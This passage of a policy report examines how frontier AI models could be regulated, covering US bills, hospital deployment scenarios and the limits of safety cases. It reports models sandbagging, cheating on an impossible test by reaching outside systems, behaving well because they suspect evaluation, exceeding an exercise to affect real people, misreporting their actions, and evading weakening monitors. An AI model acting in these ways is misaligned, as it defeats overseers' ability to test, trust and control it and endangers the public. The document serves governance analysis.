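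According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version of her bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. The government would have to justify the order, whereas in a safety case that burden falls on the developer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's revision adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

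Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest example of prior approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Any such regime must define what counts as a release, because developers also update models that are already in use.

The SAFE AI Act would extend testing to when a company starts using a model internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a given level of human oversight. One of its sponsors, Celeste Maloy, wants companies to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The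 secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months, which Hashim considers far too long.

Some people in the industry also want a company's internal work on a model to trigger a review. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. He also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The wait would work like a hold point, but it would be useful only if someone examined the model during that time.

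### What aviation and nuclear regulators ask

Regulators of aircraft and reactors start from the job an AI component does. EASA sorts applications into three levels: AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and AI that acts largely by itself. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for the first two levels. A company has to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and monitor the component in service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn, because tests of AI that continues to learn can go out of date.

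The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles on AI in 2024. They expect scrutiny to depend on how much harm a failure could cause and how much autonomy the AI has. Their existing rules on changes still apply, so an American plant that added AI to its cooling controls would have to answer the same eight questions as for any other equipment.

This approach suits a component with a narrow job, such as software that spots cracks in photographs of a pipe. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the company that installs the model usually cannot inspect the training data. But it offers a useful trigger for a new approval, because moving a system from giving advice to taking action counts as an extension even if nobody has changed the model.

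### From office letters to hospital systems

Suppose a hospital buys access to a general-purpose model to help staff draft letters and minutes. The hospital later wants to use the same model to advise on how urgently patients need care, and then as an agent that can book beds, order tests and change prescriptions.

| Use | What the developer can know | What the hospital can know | Who should file a safety case |
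|---|---|---|---|
| Office drafting | How often the model invents facts; whether it assists with dangerous requests | Which documents staff paste into it | The developer, for the model only |
| Triage adviser | How often it misjudges urgency in test cases | Who the patients are; how often nurses correct bad advice | Whoever offers it for triage, with evidence from the developer |
| Agent in hospital systems | How often it goes beyond its instructions, across all customers | What each permission allows; which actions staff can undo | The hospital, for its systems; the developer, for the model as an agent |

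A safety case would be wasted effort for a hospital that uses a model only for office drafting. A wrong date in a letter is usually easy to correct, and the hospital can handle confidentiality under its own procedures. It should still record that staff may not use the model for clinical decisions. Otherwise a clerk may paste in a patient's notes and ask how serious they look, extending the model to clinical use without anyone having decided to allow it.

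Triage is a new purpose, so the organization that chooses it should file for approval. That would be the developer if it advertises a triage adviser, a software firm if it builds one on the developer's model, or the hospital if its own staff write the instructions. In Europe, that organization would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the product would often also be a medical device.

The person who files will need figures from both the developer and the hospital. Suppose the hospital sees 200 patients a day, and 5 per cent of them, or 3,650 a year, need urgent care. The developer's tests show that the model wrongly rates 3 per cent of urgent cases as minor, or about 110 patients a year. If nurses catch 80 per cent of these errors, 22 patients a year are left waiting. If the nurses come to trust the model and catch only half, the number rises to 55. Only the developer can measure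 the model's error rate, and only the hospital can measure how many errors the nurses catch.

The American frontier laws would do little here. According to Counsel Stack, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with the worst weapons, serious crimes committed without human oversight, and models that evade control. The FRONTIER Act largely repeats this definition, which does not cover bad medical advice. The harm must also come from a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so 55 separate errors in a year would not qualify. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a June draft of the federal rules had no "single incident" requirement, but the July bill included one. Medical device law is the more natural place for a triage trigger.

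Turning the adviser into an agent removes the nurse who stood between the advice and the patient. It also creates new hazards, such as the agent following an instruction that someone has hidden in a referral letter. If the agent takes 5,000 actions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it makes five errors a day. The hospital needs to know which errors could kill someone before anyone notices, such as a wrong dose, and which are only a nuisance, such as a wrong bed booking.

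Here, the hospital and the developer should each make a safety case. The hospital grants the agent's permissions, so its case should justify each one. It might first let the agent read records, then prepare orders for a doctor to sign, and later book beds unaided, while a person continues to approve every prescription. The developer's case should cover the model as an agent, including how well it resists hidden instructions and stays within its task. The hospital cannot establish this from a few weeks of its own trials, but the developer can test thousands of attacks and learn from every customer.

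The two cases also have to stay consistent after approval. If an update raises the model's error rate to one in 200, every hospital that uses it will have 25 errors a day instead of five. The hospital should therefore insist on a fixed version, notice of updates and the right to refuse an update until it has repeated its tests. Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers, limit the permissions of AI systems and make sure they can switch off autonomous functions. Contracts are a weak substitute for a legal duty, though, because a small hospital has little power to negotiate with a large AI company.

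### Regulating the model, the use or both

The main argument for regulating the model is that some dangers exist wherever it is used. Requiring a safety case for each use would not stop criminals from seeking help with cyberattacks, because they would ignore the requirement. Only the developer can retrain the model or examine it thoroughly, and there are few developers to supervise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier companies and suggests that, with so few, the government could assess the models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. It also warns that a requirement for assessment before release constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

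A use-only regime would also miss harm that occurs before anyone offers a model to customers, as happened at Hugging Face. In a coalition letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations therefore ask for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally.

Those who prefer to regulate the use reply that nobody can measure a model's risk apart from its use. The same answer may be harmless in a novel and dangerous in an emergency department. Hospitals, banks and airlines already have specialist regulators, who know what harm an error can do in their field. A developer that had to justify every possible use might withhold a useful model, or write an argument so general that nobody could test it. Rules for models also often depend on a threshold for computing power, and a small model below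 it can still misjudge a heart attack.

Congress has so far focused mostly on AI models rather than their uses. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act did not directly cover most deployers, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that under the FRONTIER Act, companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties. The bill's July version generally left rules about deployment and use to the states, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed. This division is reasonable, but it protects patients only if a state or a medical regulator requires a new approval for the new use.

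A third option is to license the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal for charters that companies would have to renew every ten years, with separate federal approval for high-risk systems before release. A charter lets the government judge whether a company is competent and honest, but renewal every ten years is far too infrequent for reviewing changes to its products.

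In the hospital example, one reason to regulate both the model and each hospital's use of it is to avoid repeated work. Suppose a thorough assessment of the model costs £300,000 and an assessment of how one hospital uses it costs £20,000. If 400 hospitals each had to do both, they would spend £128 million. If the developer assesses the model once and each hospital assesses only its own use, the total is £8.3 million.

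When the developer and the hospital divide the work, each may assume the other has dealt with a hazard. For example, the developer may rely on a doctor checking every order, when the hospital is buying the agent because it is short of doctors. Regulators could require the developer to list the conditions its safety case depends on, and the hospital to show that it meets each one. If the hospital cannot meet a condition, it should not start using the agent until it or the developer has found another way to control the hazard.

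## What a safety case for a frontier AI model can show

A hospital that lets an AI agent order tests depends on the developer's safety case for the model, and developers have little practice writing one. Researchers first proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024 and still disagree about how much such a case can establish. Nobody can yet explain a large model's behavior in as much detail as an engineer can explain why a bridge stands.

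### A borrowed method

Two papers from 2024 shaped the proposal. Joshua Clymer and colleagues classified the arguments a developer could make that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues then described how a developer could use such an argument to decide whether to release a model, and how a regulator could check it. A developer's own safety framework typically promises extra protection once a model reaches some level of dangerous ability. Buhl and colleagues add that the developer must show both that it followed the framework and that it chose the right levels, so that a model just below one of them is safe enough to release.

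Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, took up the idea the same year, and its researchers have since published outline cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but neglected the methods behind it. Most of the AI proposals focus on the decision to release a model. The developer tests the finished model and argues that it is safe because the testers found nothing wrong. In nuclear and aircraft engineering, the safety case begins with the design. An AI developer who followed that practice would also have to justify much earlier choices, such as how much text about dangerous biology to include in the training data.

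Feakins and colleagues also found that one outline gives evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. Kelly had complained of the same fault in older industries. Clymer's group counts only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, and Feakins and colleagues question whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when someone expects it to do that much damage.

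Much of this criticism is fair, and it weakens one argument for the proposal. Supporters cite the use of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, but that precedent offers little support unless AI developers adopt those industries' methods. The critics' alternative covers a model's life from training to monitoring after release. But it is an illustration assembled from published research, so it doesn't show that a developer could complete such a case for a real model.

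### Three kinds of argument

Buhl and colleagues describe three main arguments that a developer could make. Each of them is open to a different kind of extension:

| Argument | Main claim | Typical evidence | An extension that could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot do the harm, even if someone tries to make it | Tests of dangerous abilities | A more capable version, or better tools |
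| Safeguards | The model could do the harm, but filters, monitors or restrictions would prevent it | Testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards | New users, or access to new systems |
| Trustworthiness | The model could do the harm, but it will not | Tests of behaviour; study of the model's internal workings | Longer tasks, or settings unlike the tests |

Clymer's group adds a fourth argument for much more powerful systems, based on deferring to AI advisers that people have good reason to trust. Someone would first have to make the trustworthiness argument for the advisers.

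Developers usually begin by arguing that a model is unable to cause serious harm, because this argument requires the least knowledge of how the model works. As models become more capable, developers need other arguments. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, requires safeguards before release once a model reaches "High" capability in a field such as biology, and also during development once it reaches "Critical" capability.

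### Working through an inability argument

Suppose a developer claims that its model does not enable a skilled team to make a biological weapon. Buhl and colleagues sketch a suitable target, under which the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million per year. The developer could support the claim in four steps:

1. Experts work out where such a team would need help, and agree on a red line, meaning a result that would show the model gives too much of it.
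2. Volunteers use the model on a harmless task that needs similar skills.
3. Specialists grade the results against the red line.
4. The developer adds a margin for later improvements. In the sketch, this allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software, and for extra training with up to 10 per cent of the original computing power.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. One task concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, according to the company's system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that people working without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports written with it, compared with 8.4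 days for reports written with an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

These results suggest that the model helped a great deal. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know how high the numbers would have needed to be to change the decision.

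The test is also far too small to show directly that the target is met. If all 16 participants in a trial fail, the result excludes only success rates above about 17 per cent. Suppose 100 groups seriously attempt such an attack each year. To meet the target, each attempt must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding because of the model. Showing this from test failures alone would take 3 billion participants, all of whom failed.

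The developer therefore needs an argument about the steps that the model can't help with. The developer might claim that a group with a perfect plan would still lack the laboratory skills and materials. This argument is reasonable but depends on facts outside the developer's control. If a company starts selling equipment that makes the laboratory work easy, the safety case fails even though the model hasn't changed.

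### Abilities that tests miss

Testers may not get a model to show everything it can do. In Anthropic's trial, the teams had operational problems caused partly by the product and its tools. A determined group could fix these problems or use different software. Someone trying to misuse a model can also spend months on a problem that testers abandon after two days.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Anthropic, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a model could do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring, or because people instructed it to.

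Tests can also err in the other direction, because models sometimes cheat. When AISI accidentally set a cyber test that was impossible to solve, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's testing systems. Someone who looks only at the final score may not learn how the model got it.

Safeguards have a similar problem because people who misuse models adapt. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, reported that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules but several hours for a later generation. It called this a roughly 40-fold improvement, although the testers could still get past every system's protections. Several hours of work will deter a casual user but is a small obstacle for a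 determined group, and once someone publishes a working method, others can use it without repeating that work. A safeguards argument therefore has to include how quickly the developer would detect and block a new method.

### When the model suspects a test

A trustworthiness argument depends on how the model behaves when it could do harm. In a typical alignment evaluation, testers create such an opportunity and see whether the model takes it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute did this with four earlier models. Each model worked as a coding assistant inside a simulated AI company, where it could have sabotaged safety research. The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage.

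A model that recognises it is in a simulation may behave well only for that reason. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings of December 2026. This figure, from one test of one model, includes every run in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not it concluded that it was being tested or behaved better as a result.

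Anthropic has tried to measure more directly how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In its audits, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a second AI judged whether this awareness had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that it had done so in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

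Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects nothing, its chance of behaving well in all 100 test runs is about 1 in 38,000, so a clean record would be excellent evidence that its rate of misbehaviour is below 10 per cent. But if it suspects a test in 96 of the 100 runs, only four runs can reveal the problem, and the chance of a clean record rises to 66 per cent. At that rate of suspicion, testers would need about 700 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

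Outside evaluators have already met this difficulty. In January 2026, Anthropic gave the testing organisation Apollo Research two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much more about its alignment. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, partly to detect suspicions of being tested that do not appear in its outputs.

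When a newer model behaves better than one that clearly misbehaved, its safety can still be in doubt. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being in a test. A developer has to settle that question before relying on the improvement.

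Real use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This resembles a first stage with a hold point, except that the company itself decided when to continue. Internal use can still cause harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

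### How doubt accumulates

A safety case usually needs several claims to be true at once. For the biological example, the developer might be 95 per cent certain of each of these:

- The experts found every important way in which the model could help.
- The tests drew out its full ability.
- The red line is in the right place.
- Later improvements will stay within the margin.

If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is:

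*0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 81 per cent*

The chance that at least one claim is false is therefore almost one in five. The chance of a catastrophe is much smaller, because a false claim may never lead to harm, but the developer could not truthfully claim to be 95 per cent certain of the whole argument. To do so, it would need to be about 98.7 per cent certain of each claim. With ten claims at 95 per cent each, confidence in the whole argument falls to 60 per cent.

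The claims may also depend on each other. If one mistake would make all four false and nothing else could, the chance that all four are true stays at 95 per cent. Dependence weakens layers of protection, however, because harm occurs only if every layer fails. Three independent layers that each fail 5 per cent of the time would all fail once in 8,000 attempts, but if the same trick defeats all three, harm occurs once in 20. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. Two similar models may share a weakness, much as contaminated fuel can make two engines fail together.

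Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. A developer that applies last year's reliability figure for a monitor to this year's model may therefore be too optimistic.

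### What developers do now

Anthropic's risk reports come close to safety cases. For a new model, the company argues from its previous case and states what has changed. For Mythos 5.2, it reviewed eight main claims about misalignment risk and judged that five were unchanged and three were weaker because the model was better at acting covertly and more capable in general. It still concluded that the risk was low, reasoning that the earlier argument had more support than it needed. Mowshowitz broadly accepts this, but he fears that a company that dismisses each small loss of support will keep an argument long after it has stopped being credible. Anthropic judged for itself how much support the argument could lose, but an outside reviewer could set a minimum for each claim.

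The same document shows how the burden of proof can shift away from the company. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the speed of the company's own research, and Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its use of Mythos 5.2 had that effect. It estimated that progress had become 1.88 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 recalculations gave 2 or more. A regulator who required the company to show that it was below 2 would have had to reject the claim. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

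METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already questioned an earlier Anthropic report. It spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR estimated benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also compared the public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

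METR could publish this finding, but it had no power to make Anthropic correct the report or wait for a review. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. A regulator could read such material in confidence, so the company could show it to the people who judge the case without publishing it.

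In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on the company's alignment tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who gave two reasons. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

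Shelving a finished model is expensive, so this is good evidence that internal tests can change a decision. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the choice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. This partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases begin too late. The reviewers are OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, and the document says only that they "may" examine a decision. No outside authority has to approve a model that they let through.

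Both companies now also let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

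These evaluators may see more of a model's development than many regulators ever see of a reactor's. They can warn the public, and a company may be reluctant to release a model over their objections, but they cannot stop the release. The companies invited them in, and an evaluator who fears losing access has a reason to be tactful. AISI is independent of the companies, but Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that it does not approve or ban models either.

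### The dispute over whether to write one

Supporters say that a safety case forces a developer to state its assumptions. Buhl and colleagues think a safety case leaves the developer free to choose methods that suit its system, while the stated assumptions help the developer and outsiders find weak points. For example, Anthropic had written down a speed threshold and an estimate, so a blogger could compare them and see that the estimate did not exclude the threshold.

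Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning, and would rather they focused on collecting evidence. His worry resembles Leveson's about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both views could be right about different companies, since a team that starts writing its safety case a week before release has little time to do more than defend the decision to release.

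A more fundamental objection is that nobody can yet write a convincing case for the gravest risks. Supporters largely concede this. Buhl and colleagues say that researchers do not know how to assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous abilities. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and says that new behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. An inability argument fails once a model has the ability, and evidence that a model is trustworthy is weak when the model can tell it is being tested. Safety cases for the most capable models therefore have to rely mostly on safeguards.

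Others doubt that a regulator would have time to review each model. OpenAI had a candidate for GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it released GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz complained that the cycle had become too fast. NOPSEMA, the Australian offshore regulator, allows itself 30 days for only its first response to a revised safety case. At that speed, an AI regulator would still be reviewing one model when the next application arrived. It could review only the changes, as Anthropic's reports do, and require a complete new case after a certain number of updates or a certain total gain in ability. If that still takes longer than the developer wants to wait, the developer can release less often. A short release cycle is a commercial choice and should not exempt a developer from review, just as buying aircraft more often would not exempt an airline.

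### If no adequate case is possible

A regulator who receives an inadequate case can refuse permission, limit its scope or accept a weaker standard.

Limiting the scope is usually the best first step, provided the limit addresses the claim the developer could not support. If the concern is misuse by strangers, the regulator could restrict the model to a small group of known laboratories. If the concern is whether the model stays within its instructions, the number of customers matters less than what the model can access, so the regulator might forbid internet access or require a person to approve each action. OpenAI has adopted a limit of this kind for itself and now holds that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access.

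Some dangers remain however narrow the permission is. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. If the developer can't show that the model is safe whoever uses it, the regulator should refuse to let it publish the weights, even if it allows the developer to offer the same model through its own monitored service. The regulator should also refuse permission when a single failure could be catastrophic and no limit would contain it. Whenever it refuses, it should tell the developer which claim failed and what evidence would support that claim, so that the developer can improve the case.

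Refusing permission can also do harm, and a regulator may sometimes decide that the harm is too great. Suppose criminals already have a model that finds flaws in hospital software, and a developer offers a better one to the people who repair them. The regulator might allow it on weaker evidence than usual. It should then publish which claims have not been shown, who decided to accept the risk, what benefit justifies it and when the permission ends. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk did not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. If competition is a reason to accept more risk, a public authority should make that decision, because the company gains from the release and other people bear much of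 the risk.

Even under a weaker standard of proof, the developer must still take precautions. Feakins and colleagues point out that a risk assessment breaks down if it treats human extinction as an infinite harm, since even a negligible chance of it would then outweigh everything else. They suggest using ALARP to avoid this problem. At HSE's current value for preventing a death, a precaution that removed a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would be worth about £18 billion, before any disproportion factor. Nobody can estimate such a chance with any confidence, but judging by this figure, a few months' delay or a much larger testing budget would rarely be grossly disproportionate if the risk is real.

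When a permission of this kind expires, renewal should depend on whether the developer can now support the claim that was missing. Six months without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence about the risk of such a rare event.
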